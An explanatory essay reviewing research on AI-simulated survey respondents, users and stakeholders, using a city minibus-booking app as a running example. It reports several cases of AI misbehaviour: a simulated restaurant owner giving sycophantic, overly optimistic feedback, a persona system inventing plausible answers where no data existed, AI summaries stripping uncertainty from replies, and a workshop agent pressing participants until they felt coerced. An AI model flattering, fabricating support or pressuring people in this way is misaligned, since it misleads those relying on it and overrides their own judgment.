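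Questions about everyday life had the same problem. When asked how often they have trouble falling asleep, 6% of people said every day and 10% said never. Among the twins, both figures round to zero, and 77% answered "some days". Similarly, 13% of people had visited ten or more countries, compared with 1% of twins. The 6% of people who have trouble falling asleep every day match the invented share of minibus riders on dialysis. Almost none of the thousands of twins were in that 6% group, even though each had a far more detailed profile than the city's.

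Some of the missing answers were in the middle. On whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them, 98% of twins chose China. Only 42% of people did, while 10% chose the United States, 24% thought that both benefit equally and 19% were not sure. Pew Research Center found that Opus tended towards middle options such as "somewhat", while GPT-5.1 tended towards the ends of scales. Both models wrongly showed nearly all Americans as concerned about the price of gasoline, but most of GPT-5.1's answers were "very concerned" and most of Opus's were "somewhat concerned". If the city wanted to know whether riders mildly dislike the app or would fight it, its choice of model could determine the answer.

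Pew Research Center also found that the twins expressed uncertainty less often than people did. On opinion questions that offered "not sure" as an option, people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%. Unlike the models in the European study, these twins did not have to give a definite answer. Many questions offered "not sure", and the instructions said it was realistic for a respondent not to know about some topics.

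On 13 factual questions, on topics such as NATO and the US Constitution, people were right about half the time and twins about 80% of the time. 98% of twins correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of people. Twins that didn't give the correct answer nearly always answered "not sure" rather than choosing a wrong one. If this also happens with questions about a booking screen, simulated riders would be a poor test of whether the app's instructions are clear, because such a test is meant to find the people who misunderstand them.

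### Elections

Elections provide a check that does not rely on another survey. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a model written descriptions of thousands of participants in American election surveys from 2012 to 2020, and its predictions matched 90% of their actual vote choices. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* cites this result but points out that in most tests of this kind the model may have read about the outcomes during training, so good performance could be partly memory.

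To rule this out, Verasight forecast 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which is newer than Opus 4.6. For each state, the firm drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million voter types, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and national party identification figures. The model estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

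The simulation missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and the average of real polls on the same date missed it by 6.4. Verasight calculated these as root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight. The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners and the polls 10. Both leaned too far towards the Republicans, by an average of 5.7 points for the simulation and 3.8 for the polls. Without that lean, the errors would be about 6 and 5 points.

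Verasight sells surveys of its own human panel, so it benefits from this result. The figures don't count heavily against simulated answers. A miss of 8.3 points in the margin between two candidates is about 4 points in each one's share, much smaller than the typical error in Pew's surveys. With only 14 races, some of the polls' advantage could be luck.

But an election is an unusually easy case, as Verasight suggests. Voters mostly choose between two parties, and their party identification and past votes strongly predict their choice. Verasight had also built the 2024 results into its personas, which probably explains some of the accuracy. Its largest errors were for people without a firm party allegiance, such as independents, the young and those who had not voted in 2024. The minibus riders may be closer to these groups, and so harder to simulate, because booking by phone is not a party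 issue.

Verasight also compared its simulated subgroups with those in a poll of voters. The simulation generally got the direction of the differences between groups right (the correlation was 0.79) but made them too small, whereas Pew's twins made them too large. The two may err in opposite directions because Verasight recorded probabilities, while each of Pew's twins had to give one definite answer. Verasight counts a persona with a 60% chance of voting Republican as 0.6 of a Republican vote. If a model that must give one answer always gives the likelier one, a group that leans 60% one way can come out as 100%.

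Another simulation of the 2026 elections erred in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated a week of polling on the House of Representatives. They gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. Compared with using only demographic details, these additions correctly moved the estimate towards the Democrats, but much too far. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. This comparison is with polls, not the election result. Still, one simulation leaned Republican and another leaned Democratic in the same election year, so a pollster cannot correct the next one by subtracting a known bias.

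### Choices between designs

People write much less about their opinions of screen layouts than about national politics. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, tested models on 29 preference tests, in which people see two or more versions of a design and pick the one they prefer. Organisations had run these tests for their own purposes, with 2,073 participants and 78 choices in total. The researchers gave the models the same pictures and questions, and a description of the participants.

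With GPT-4.1, the simulation's top choice matched people's top choice in 53% of tasks, so a team that followed it would have picked a less popular design in about 37 of the 78 tasks. Random guessing would probably have been right about 40% of the time, because the generated answers covered an average of 2.6 versions per task. GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons before it answers, matched people in 65% of tasks, which leaves about 27 wrong decisions. Neither GPT-5.2 nor the other settings tested improved the match with people's choices by a statistically significant amount.

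The simulation also tended to make the options look more evenly matched than they were. On a scale from 0 (everyone picks the same version) to 1 (every version gets an equal share), the simulated choices averaged 0.93 and people's averaged 0.86. Kuric and colleagues argue that this false balance encourages designers to follow their own taste, since a team that sees three versions nearly tied has no obvious reason to abandon the one it already likes.

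These figures come from the mega-persona method, where one request describes the whole audience. With the city's method, which uses a separate request for each persona, the distribution of choices differed significantly from the human one in 91% of tasks, compared with 44% for the mega-persona. The replies were concentrated on one or two versions. Detailed descriptions of the audience made almost no difference. When the researchers left them out, the distributions differed in 46% of tasks. The city's work on varying age, disability and district may therefore have achieved very little.

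The models gave unreliable reasons even when their top choice was correct. Some replies praised the visibility of buttons that were identical in every version. Unlike people's replies, the generated ones never expressed open dislike of all the options or objected to an unfamiliar word or to sharing personal information. A team could therefore pick the right design without learning what was wrong with it.

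In the first-click tests described earlier, Kuric and colleagues found a better match on the most-clicked element, which was the same for GPT-4.1 and people in 71% of 45 tasks. In the other tasks, about 13, a team relying on the simulation would have been wrong about where people click most. Teams also run these tests to learn which wrong elements people click, and the simulation was weaker here. It usually put the great majority of its clicks on one element, correct or not, and its clicks covered an average of 5.4 elements per task, compared with 9 for people.

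A team relying on the simulation would have made several mistakes. Some people confused two similar labels, and others gave up on the page and clicked the contact link. The simulation omitted these clicks, so the team would have kept the confusing label. The simulation also sent clicks to the search box when most people used the menu, so the team might have spent time improving the wrong feature. In one test, the generated replies were overwhelmingly against a word with a new meaning and in favor of a more traditional one. Relying on these replies, the team would have dropped the word, even though people had no serious trouble understanding it and saw some advantages in it. They had noticed that it was new, but they accepted it.

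The same model with the same settings spread preferences too evenly but concentrated clicks too much, so making its output more varied could not fix both.

The preference paper declares no relevant financial interests, although the researchers have ties to UXtweak. UXtweak's customers supplied the data, and their designs are confidential, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the analysis. But the researchers chose at random which customers to ask for access, which makes it less likely that they picked studies to make the models look bad. Both papers tested only OpenAI's models and none newer than GPT-5.2, so they don't show how a current model would do.

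### Interviews, digital twins and averages

The best-known favourable result is from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used information from about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews, to build a simulation of each person. They then gave both the people and the simulations questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

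Park and colleagues' 85% compares how often the simulations matched people's answers with how often people repeated their own answers, so it is not the raw share of matches. If someone gives the same answer again 80% of the time and the simulation matches 68% of their answers, the score is 68 divided by 80, or 85%. This is a fair way to treat people who change their minds, and the result suggests that a long interview can support good predictions of a person's answers to a general survey. But the method required a two-hour interview with each person, which the city hoped to avoid.

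There is also good evidence that models can predict averages. Peng and colleagues built digital twins from people's earlier survey answers and used them to predict the same people's answers in 19 new studies. Ahn and colleagues analysed these studies, which they call the Megastudy. Across 133 questions, the average simulated answer correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer, so the model was fairly good at predicting which questions would get high or low answers. Kuric and colleagues mention a similar finding by Brand and co-authors, that simulated willingness to pay for product features matched that of the general audience but not that of specific demographic groups.

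Simulated answers might be useful to a team that needs only a rough ranking, such as which of ten complaints about buses is the most common. Even if the ranking is right, an AI twin may not reflect anything specific to the person it imitates, although the usual accuracy scores can make it look as if it does.

### A high score with no knowledge of anyone

Suppose three minibus riders rate their agreement with four statements from 0 to 100. A model has only the average rating for each statement, so it predicts that average for every rider.

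| Statement | Rider A | Rider B | Rider C | Average | Prediction for every rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses should arrive on time | 100 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| The drivers are helpful | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| I would book by app | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| I would pay a higher fare | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The model's 12 predictions miss by 8.3 points on average, which makes it "92% accurate", and their correlation with the riders' answers is 0.94. These figures are impressive for a digital twin, but the model scores well because nearly everyone wants punctual buses and hardly anyone wants a higher fare. It made the same prediction for rider A, who leans towards the app, as for rider B, who does not want it.

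Subtracting the average for each statement exposes this. On booking by app, rider A is 20 points above the average, B is 20 below and C is exactly on it. After the subtraction, the model's prediction is 0 for all three. Ahn and colleagues call such a model an item-mean surrogate, where an item is a survey question.

They applied this test to four public datasets, including the Megastudy and the election surveys that Argyle and colleagues had used. They measured the squared correlation between people's real and predicted deviations from the average, where 100% would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. The results ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%, with the highest from the election surveys. A baseline that predicts the average answer for everyone, as in the table, was more accurate than the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

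The baseline has an unfair advantage if the aim is to replace a survey, because it is calculated from other people's answers to the same question. The city turned to a model because it has no such answers. The comparison therefore shows that the models could have got their scores without any information about individuals, not that they are useless. Their predictions did contain a little such information. When Ahn and colleagues gave each Megastudy participant's predictions to somebody else, the figure for that dataset fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

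People answer partly at random, which nobody can predict, but this explains only part of the twins' failure. In one of the datasets, Twin-2K-500, the 2,058 participants answered some of the questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation around the average is stable from one occasion to the next. The model accounted for 5.3% of the variation in this dataset, about 9% of what a perfect predictor could achieve.

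Of the 61 points of stable variation, 6.4 come from some people giving higher answers than others to nearly everything. The remaining 54.8 come from how a particular person answers a particular question. An example in the minibus case would be a rider who likes technology and owns a good phone but still wants to keep the phone line because she cannot know when her dialysis will finish. The model recovered about a third of the 6.4 points but only a tenth of the 54.8.

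On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points in this second part, but on the 29 questions outside that task, it recovered only 0.4 of 49.7. The profiles may have contained more information relevant to policy, or the model may have used that information better, and the analysis cannot separate these explanations. Either way, success on political questions is weak evidence that the model can simulate people's feedback on an app for booking a minibus.

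Richer profiles helped, but not much. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's result rose from 0.1% with no profile to 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full record of a person's earlier surveys. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.2% and 3.4%. A simple statistical method scored 9% with the same records, so the records contained more information than the models' scores reflected, though the method had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question.

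Further training on human answers made the output look more realistic but made individual predictions worse. In the Megastudy, the spread of simulated answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the part of the variation that the model recovered on particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points. Simulated twins can thus disagree about as much as people do, but with opinions assigned to the wrong twins. A designer who judged the replies by their variety would see an improvement.

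Ahn and colleagues did not retest the simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews. Those simulations drew on richer material than most personas, so they may capture more about individuals, but the 85% does not show how much. This gap is common. Of 52 studies that used simulated answers, 35 checked only averages, 11 also checked how the answers were spread, and 6 compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions. None of those six reported how well the simple average would have predicted the same answers.

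Whether this matters depends on what a team wants to know. If a city needs only the percentage of riders who would accept the app, mistakes about individuals can cancel out, and the errors in the opinion polls are the main concern. To learn which riders would lose out, or what a particular rider would say, the city needs predictions about individuals. For these, the best guide in the Twin-2K-500 data was the person's own earlier answer to the same question, which recovered 58% of the stable variation on particular questions, compared with about 10% for the model.

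## How simulated feedback comes to be treated as evidence

A wrong simulated answer does no harm if nobody relies on it. Whether the city closes the phone line because of the 78% figure depends on how much the staff believe it and what they tell the people who decide. A few small experiments have looked at how much people believe simulated feedback.

### When a persona has no data for an answer

*You Always Get an Answer* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when no data supports a persona's answer. The study used Survey2Persona, a system that sorts survey respondents into groups with similar answers, gives each group a name and a profile, and lets the user chat with it. For each question, the software looks up related survey results and passes them to a language model, which generates the reply. The two personas, Linda and Mark, were built from a Pew survey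 about artificial intelligence with 10,260 American respondents.

The 54 participants, most of them researchers, imagined working for a company that makes AI products, where their supervisor wanted seven facts about the persona. One question was how the persona felt about generative AI in social media writing. Participants could answer that the persona was opposed, in favour or not sure, that it refused to answer, or that there was no answer. Only the last option was correct, because the survey did not cover the topic.

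Some participants received a short statement that the survey contained no information on this, but 28 of the 54 received a plausible answer. According to one such reply, the group was unsure about programs that find false information on social media, and 72% of it preferred accurate decisions to quick ones. These appear to be real survey results, but for a different question. Half of the 28 replies mentioned that the data was missing but still gave figures on a related topic.

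Of the 28 people who received a plausible answer, 16 got the question wrong. The paper's counts also make it possible to work out how much the mention of missing data helped:

| Reply | Participants | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible answer, no mention of missing data | 14 | 11 |
| Plausible answer, with a mention of missing data | 14 | 5 |
| No plausible answer | 26 | 1 |

A disclaimer seems to help a good deal, but it works much better when the reply contains nothing that looks like an answer. The groups are small, and the researchers did not control who received which reply, so the exact proportions mean little.

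The experiment may overstate how many people were fooled, because it counted "not sure" as wrong. Someone who had understood the problem could still have chosen that option, and one participant said aloud, "It has no specific information so I'm not sure." The experiment may also understate the problem, because the answer form listed "no answer" as an option, which reminded people that there might not be one, and the city's spreadsheet doesn't give its staff that reminder.

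Participants did little to investigate, although the task let them consult only the persona and not the survey itself. Forty-eight asked the question once and moved on. The other six asked again and got more replies stating that there was no data, but two of them still answered wrongly. Several participants complained that the replies were too long, and one wondered aloud whether the system was hallucinating. Another asked "Are you sure?" and got an apology, followed by the text of an unrelated survey question.

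### High ratings for personas that people recognise as artificial

People might be more careful if they knew a model had written the text they were reading. Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025), in *The Impostor is Among Us*, asked ten people with a background in human-computer interaction to write one persona each without using AI, and had GPT-4o generate ten more. They recruited 54 people online, not selected for design experience, to rate all 20 on seven-point scales. The raters knew that some of the personas were AI-generated, but not which ones.

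On average, the raters could tell the two kinds of persona apart, though far from perfectly. They still rated the generated personas as clearer, more consistent, more positive and more informative for someone designing an app, and these differences were large by the usual standards for such tests. They also rated the generated personas as more stereotypical, but that difference was smaller. They found the two kinds almost equally believable.

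The generated personas were all aged between 27 and 50 and had office jobs in technology, business or management. The human-written personas included a ten-year-old, a firefighter, a gardener and several pensioners. One of them, Henriette Bauer, is 72, worries about scams and has kept a smartphone in a drawer for three years. She would be more useful to the minibus project than the generated 28-year-old digital marketer who embraces new tools. The comparison is a little unfair, since the prompt asked only for "10 user personas" and the city would ask for older people. But the raters judged one persona at a time, so the rating task could not have shown them that the generated set had no pensioners.

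The raters' reasons were often unreliable. Many took consistency as a sign of a human author, although they had rated the generated personas as more consistent. One thought a person had written a generated persona because the character had a passion for cultural diversity and travel. Raters also disagreed about whether grammatical mistakes pointed to a human or a machine.

None of the 20 personas described a real user, and the human authors had not interviewed anyone to write theirs. The study therefore measures how readers perceive the personas and cannot show which set would lead to a better app. It does suggest that readers can recognise a text as artificial and still find it informative.

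### What makes a reply convincing

The generated personas received higher ratings for clarity and consistency, which can lead people to mistake an internally consistent description for an accurate one. *The Representation Crisis*, an essay on synthetic users, calls this mistake the "coherence illusion". A real rider may be less coherent. She might praise the app and then ask for the dispatcher's number, and an interviewer could find out why.

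The evidence on personal detail is weaker and comes from how raters explained their guesses about authorship. They often cited feelings or personal experiences as signs that a person had written the description, and such details misled some of them into thinking that a person had written a generated persona. The descriptions were in the third person, and the study did not test whether a first-person reply would make a planning committee more likely to act, though that is a reasonable guess.

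The claim that large numbers of simulated replies mislead people has so far been argued, not tested. In *Stepford Twins and Potemkin Engineering*, Muller and Seaborn compare synthetic personas to the fake villages, populated by actors, that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built for Catherine the Great's tour of newly conquered lands. Potemkin could move the whole set to the next stop on her route, and a team can likewise carry a "Potemkin persona" from one stage of a project to the next without anyone checking whether such a user exists. Muller and Seaborn suggest that a crowd of these personas deceives more effectively than one, since people tend to judge quantity by counting items. A thousand replies feel like a great deal of evidence, even though the last 900 add almost nothing, as the arithmetic of sample size showed. They also expect a persona that answers questions to be more persuasive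 than the older kind on a poster, but they ran no experiment on either point.

Their other image comes from *The Stepford Wives*, a novel in which husbands replace their wives with obedient robots. They argue that synthetic users seldom surprise the team that made them, so the team learns only what it put in. This claim is too strong. *Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul* (St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei, 2026) reports on nine months of using language models in research for future cars. One model generated a trip to adopt a dog, which the team had not thought of, although some of its members had made such trips. A model can evidently remind people of things they have overlooked. The team still had to find out whether the trip mattered to drivers.

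Simulated transcripts and charts probably seem credible because a transcript usually means that somebody held an interview, and a bar chart of opinions usually means that somebody ran a survey. Simulated charts can also look more decisive than real ones. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 100% of the digital twins answered that China's influence had been getting stronger, compared with 62% of people. None of the studies here tested whether readers trust a simulated result more when it is presented as a chart or a transcript.

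Vivid detail raises a further problem if the city wants to know why people would accept the app. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, explain it with the Bass model, a formula for how new products spread:

share of people who adopt in the next period = (*p* + *q* × *F*) × (1 − *F*),

where *F* is the share who have already adopted, *p* is the influence of advertising and the media, and *q* is the influence of other people. Suppose that 20% of riders already use the app, with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.4. Then (0.03 + 0.08) × 0.8, or about 9% of all riders, would take it up in the next period. Doubling *q* raises this to about 15%, so the modeller can see exactly what word of mouth contributes.

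Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 simulated consumers who talk to one another about a new product. The simulation would produce thousands of pages of plausible conversation and a curve of rising adoption. But no number in the system would correspond to *q*, so to change the influence of friends, the modeller would have to rewrite prompts, which would change other things as well. Zeng and colleagues write that such agents "generate stories rather than reveal explanations". The conversations would contain many reasons, but none of them need have caused the curve.

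This is a thought experiment; nobody built the simulation or showed it to readers. It supports a claim about what the transcripts can prove, but not about how persuasive they are. Zeng and colleagues also think simulated people suit some purposes well, such as practising a negotiation with stakeholders or trying out speculative ideas, where a good story may be enough.

### Knowing that it is a guess and relying on it anyway

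A team could accept all of this, label its simulated feedback "speculative", and still rely on it. Pyae (2026), in *AI-Generated 3D Environments as Speculative Mediators in More-Than-Human Design*, observed something like this in a 90-minute workshop at a university in Bangkok. Five participants with backgrounds in engineering, geology and sustainability proposed changes to a campus footbridge to account for birds, insects and plants as well as people. They looked for traces of these stakeholders, such as droppings on the railings, and wrote prompts for software that generated a three-dimensional scene they could walk through on a screen.

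The facilitator had told the five participants to treat the software as a "speculative mirror", not as a way to validate a design. All five recognised that the scenes were speculative. One said that nature looked curated instead of wild, and another that the scenes were more harmonious than real ecosystems. Yet participants also used the scenes as fixed points in their reasoning, and one reported relying on the generated bridge to make decisions. Walking through a scene made it seem more authoritative to them, but also helped them notice where it differed from the bridge they had just visited.

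Some of the confidence arose before the software generated anything. Participants had collected partial and uncertain signs on the bridge, but they wrote their prompts as specifications. One added nesting cavities and a particular kind of decking that she had not observed. The city's staff would do much the same if they turned a vague sense that "some older riders struggle with phones" into a persona with an exact age, a diagnosis and a daily routine.

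Pyae calls the unresolved tension "productive provisionality" and argues that it can help designers reflect on their assumptions. That may be right for people who have just walked across the real bridge and can compare the two. With five participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show how common the wavering is. The study also concerned scenes rather than statements by simulated people. But similar wavering is easy to imagine in the minibus project, where someone might open a meeting by calling the replies "only a simulation" and, half an hour later, settle an argument with "most residents wanted to book at night".

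### From a reply to a requirement

Once feedback leaves the people who generated it, its readers may not even know that there is anything to be cautious about. Suppose that one of the city's 1,000 replies begins with a condition. It might travel through the organisation like this:

| Document | Wording | What this copy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | "If the app is easy to use, I could finally book at night instead of waiting on hold." | Nothing yet: the row includes the prompt and the name of the model |
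| Slide for the project team | "I could finally book at night." Margaret, 67, wheelchair user | The condition, and the fact that Margaret is a persona |
| Summary for the transport committee | 78% of disabled residents would accept booking by app | The word "simulated" |
| Requirements for the software supplier | Residents will book by app. Source: resident research | The other 22% |

Nobody in this chain has to lie for the origin of the feedback to be lost. Each person shortens a document for a busier reader, and the origin is easy to cut because it is not part of the finding. A supplier who asked for the "resident research" would receive the committee's summary and could not tell from it that no residents took part.

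St. Gray and colleagues' experience suggests how some of these steps happen. They described a digital avatar for the car to their simulated customers. One replied that if it could reduce stress by providing traffic updates, it "might be a feature I'd consider using". There were too many replies to read, so the researchers had a model summarise them. The summary said the avatar was "seen as a virtual companion that can provide comfort and reduce stress", which removed the doubt and presented a possible benefit as an established one. A large simulated sample makes it more likely that a team will need generated summaries of the generated replies.

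AI analysis can also obscure where feedback from real people came from. In another study, the same team recorded drivers and passengers and analysed the recordings with commercial AI software. One automatic note reported that "they" were concerned about the low capacity of a memory card. The software had picked up the moderator's voice and presented the remark as a finding about the participants. It also generated general findings without linking them to the supporting moments in the recordings, so the team could check a surprising finding only by repeating the analysis.

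St. Gray and colleagues also found that early generated "insights" fed into later ones. In the city's case, the statement that residents will book by app could go into the next persona prompts as background, and the new replies would then seem to confirm it. *The Representation Crisis* describes this risk in general terms, as design assumptions that teams come to treat as "discovered user truths", but it gives no cases. St. Gray and colleagues did not follow a single reply through to a product decision. The complete chain in the table is therefore an illustration, although the team in the car study saw several of its steps.

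### Simulated answers published as a poll

In at least one documented case, simulated results reached the public as a survey of people. According to Futurism's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, the news site Axios published a story about maternal health in the United States that quoted findings from a company called Aaru as if they came from American adults. Axios later added an editor's note identifying Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm". Futurism blames Axios for the omission but does not explain how it happened. Anyone who copied the figures before the correction would have taken them for poll results.

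Two cases of deliberate fraud show how widely poll numbers can spread even when nobody was polled. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, August 2026) reports that a polling firm confessed to faking results in two prominent election races. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a similar confession in October by a firm called Wedgewood Polls. Major poll aggregators, including the New York Times, had picked up Wedgewood's numbers, and one aggregator later removed 17 of the firm's polls. By then the firm had also appeared in AI systems' answers to voters' questions about 15 races.

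Both firms invented their results on purpose, whether or not a language model helped, so these cases are not examples of feedback hallucination. But like the transport committee, the aggregators had a percentage and a source that sounded respectable. Wedgewood confessed after one aggregator examined its raw data and asked for an explanation. A committee member could make a similar check by asking to see the interviews, or just by asking how the city found the residents.

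### Whether experience protects people

Some professional researchers know better than to take such material at face value. St. Gray and colleagues were impressed at first by how well the generated journeys fitted the personas, but after comparing several, they noticed how predictable and cheerful the stories were. When they questioned odd details, the answers were general. Most of the results were so generic that nobody on the team wanted to put their name to them.

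Their doubts were partly justified. When they later tested a prototype of the avatar with real people, many of the themes from the simulated feedback came up again. But the proportions who preferred each version were completely different, and people raised new issues after sitting in the car and driving with the avatar. The team could reasonably have used the simulation to list possible topics, but not to estimate how many people would prefer each version.

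However, this is one unusually careful team's account of its own work. Its members had written the prompts themselves, spent at least a hundred hours with the models and kept detailed notes. Even so, they wondered whether they would have bothered to confirm findings that "feel" right if the tools had worked better. People who build a simulated agent may also come to trust it too much.

Kaate and colleagues found that neither participants' professions nor their years of experience with personas or chatbots made a significant difference to whether they recognised the unanswerable question. This is weak evidence that experience does not help. Only 28 people received a plausible answer, so the analysis could have missed a small or moderate effect, and years of using chatbots are not the same as training in how to check their answers. But most participants were researchers, and more than half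 of the people who received a plausible answer still got the question wrong.

None of these studies gave trained designers the same feedback with and without a "simulated" label and compared their decisions, which would be a more direct test. Even perfect training would protect only people who knew the feedback was simulated. In the minibus example, the staff who wrote the personas could discount the 78%, but the supplier would see only a requirement based on "resident research".

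## Simulated stakeholders in participatory design projects

Researchers have used simulated stakeholders in projects on city transport, flood recovery, stroke rehabilitation and stadium evacuation. Real people reacted to most of these simulations, but they were usually designers, officials or relatives, and rarely the people being simulated.

### Avatars in place of Montreal's residents

Yu and McKinley (2024), in *Synthetic Participatory Planning of Shared Automated Electric Mobility Systems*, simulated a whole participatory process. They used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to plan driverless electric transport in Montreal up to 2044. They first had the model create ten stakeholders, then prompted it for three rounds of the Delphi method, in which panel members give their judgments separately, see a summary and revise them. This produced a list of weighted objectives. Further prompts asked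 for a 90-minute brainstorm to produce three plans, and then for scores and a recommendation. The Delphi method and the 90-minute length existed only as instructions in the prompts, and the software did not simulate the individual conversations.

The ten avatars in the published example were a city planner, a transport engineer, a policy maker, an environmental advocate, a technology entrepreneur, an academic, a business owner, a transit official, a safety official and a community representative, with no ordinary passenger among them. Larger teams sometimes included a commuter or a disability rights activist, but when Yu and McKinley asked for one stakeholder, the model was most likely to create an urban planner.

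The avatars then weighted and scored the plans:

| Objective | Weight | Environmental plan | Equity plan | Technology plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow | 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Environment | 0.15 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Equity | 0.10 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Links with existing infrastructure | 0.30 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Technological innovation | 0.30 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Weighted score | | 7.75 | 5.55 | 7.60 |

The environmental plan won narrowly. If equity had a weight of 0.05 and traffic flow 0.20, the technology plan would win by 7.85 to 7.75. Residents might want to argue about how much equity should count compared with traffic, but here the model set the weights, and it gave innovation three times the weight of equity.

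Yu and McKinley conclude that digital avatars "significantly broaden stakeholder engagement". Their study does not support this, because no Montreal resident or other real stakeholder took part, and they never compared the avatars' priorities with those of residents. They compared their results with the output of a single simulated expert, which could show only that the longer procedure gave a fuller and more controllable plan. The city had published the results of citizen focus groups and was collecting comments on its own plan for 2050, so real views were available. Yu and McKinley consulted such reports when they designed the prompts, but the prompts they print contain nothing from them. They suggest running a real process and comparing it with the simulated average, which would have tested their claim. They do not describe any city decision that followed from the simulation.

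### Designers' doubts about "Alice"

In the Montreal project, nobody outside the research team had to work with the avatars. Deep, Bharadhidasan and Kocaballi (2025), in *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic*, gave eight professional designers (six in Sydney and two in India) a simulated customer called "Alice", who owned a farm-to-table restaurant. GPT-4 generated the persona and played it, mostly by voice, with instructions to keep its answers short and include pauses and fillers such as "umm". Over 30 to 40 minutes, each designer interviewed Alice about the business, tried out ideas and asked for comments on drawings of an app.

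The designers found Alice useful, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 in all three activities. They disagreed about whether it could pass for a real person. The four designers with less than five years' experience gave a median rating of 6 for this, and the four with more gave 4. Groups of four are too small to show that experience makes designers more sceptical.

Four of the eight complained that Alice was too optimistic. One designer asked whether a two-hour class on organic farming would bring the restaurant more customers. Alice replied that it "could be really effective" but did not say who would staff the class or what it would cost. The same designer later remarked that "according to her, everything was feasible". Another missed the bluntness of real usability tests, in which annoyed people say they hate something. Alice also described features that were not in the drawings, an error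 similar to the praise for missing icons in the first-click tests.

This is weak evidence of sycophancy in a simulated stakeholder, a setting that most research on sycophancy does not cover. Deep and colleagues blame training on human feedback but did not test that explanation. Some of the designers' questions were also leading, such as whether an app was something Alice would like. Most importantly, nobody asked a real restaurant owner the same questions. The designers compared Alice with their memories of other users, and a real owner might have loved the farming class.

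The restaurant was hypothetical, so the exercise changed no product. The designers agreed that such personas should complement research with real users, but one was pleased to be able to question Alice immediately instead of spending time recruiting a range of customers. A team can sincerely call a simulation a supplement and still value it for removing the need to find people.

### A wetland with a researcher's voice

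*AI‐Supported Participatory Workshops* (Tomitsch, Fredericks and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops in Australia. In the third, an agent called Sage represented a river wetland and its species, which, unlike human stakeholders, cannot be asked for their views. Twelve people at an academic conference played the residents and officials of Casuarina Waters, an invented suburb that had just flooded, and had to decide whether to rebuild it or move to higher ground. Sage's voice came from a speaker in a box on the table. ChatGPT generated its lines, and a researcher in another room read them aloud.

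The participants treated Sage as a member of the group. One said its interruptions were a reminder of nature's agency, and the group wondered whether the wetland had a vote. Some found Sage convincing because of the "stutter" and "emotion" in its voice, but these came from the researcher. Others suggested giving it an Indigenous voice to convey "knowledge", which would have attributed the generated text to a second group that had not supplied it. Tomitsch and colleagues acknowledge that, as non-Indigenous researchers, they cannot represent Indigenous knowledge, and that a model trained on human language cannot really capture a non-human perspective.

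An earlier workshop, with nine professionals experienced in community engagement, used Sage to help run the discussion instead. Participants stopped talking to listen to its long answers, and one person playing the mayor quoted it to calm an argument. Sage pressed the group to reach a decision, and the group did, but participants said afterwards that they had felt coerced. A simulated voice in a workshop can therefore change what the real people in the room feel free to say or decide, as well as supply bad information.

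A planner can't check Sage's statements with the wetland itself, but could compare them with flood records and species surveys, or ask ecologists and people who have long known the river. Tomitsch and colleagues researched a real river to prepare Sage's answers, but they report no such check on what it said. They also invented the residents, using cards they wrote from their own experience of community projects. The suburb was fictional, so the workshops changed no real plan. Tomitsch and colleagues recommend this kind of role-play as a first step before work with an actual community and warn against using it as a shortcut.

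### Synthetic stroke patients

In *Human–AI co-research on design and evaluation of Embodied Conversational Agent*, Lekova, Tsvetkova and Stefanov (2026) used simulated patients to test a talking robot that coaches people through rehabilitation at home after a stroke. They wanted to find faults before exposing vulnerable people to the system. Models generated 48 patients, each with a clinical profile and a set of worries, and a script ran ten sessions for each over a simulated month. Lekova and colleagues call these profiles "synthetic digital twins", though none was a copy of a real person.

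The simulated patients were more consistent and predictable than real ones. The researchers removed 15 profiles from an early set because they were duplicates or seemed contradictory. One listed limited mobility, but the patient complained of not finding the right words. A real stroke patient can easily have both problems. The script also made each session move from a problem to its effects, then to feelings, reflection and a small improvement. A patient who is getting steadily worse does not fit this pattern, but a coach working unsupervised in someone's home will have to deal with such patients.

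The simulation was useful for testing the software. The language models behind the coach gave 2,905 replies, and 792 of them (27%) contradicted the patient's profile at least once. Many of these errors were about walking aids and similar devices, and some were about which side of the body the stroke had affected. Lekova and colleagues stress that fewer than 5% of the replies had more than one contradiction, but a single one could make a patient exercise the wrong arm. Finding these errors before any patient heard them did not require the simulated patients to feel what real patients feel.

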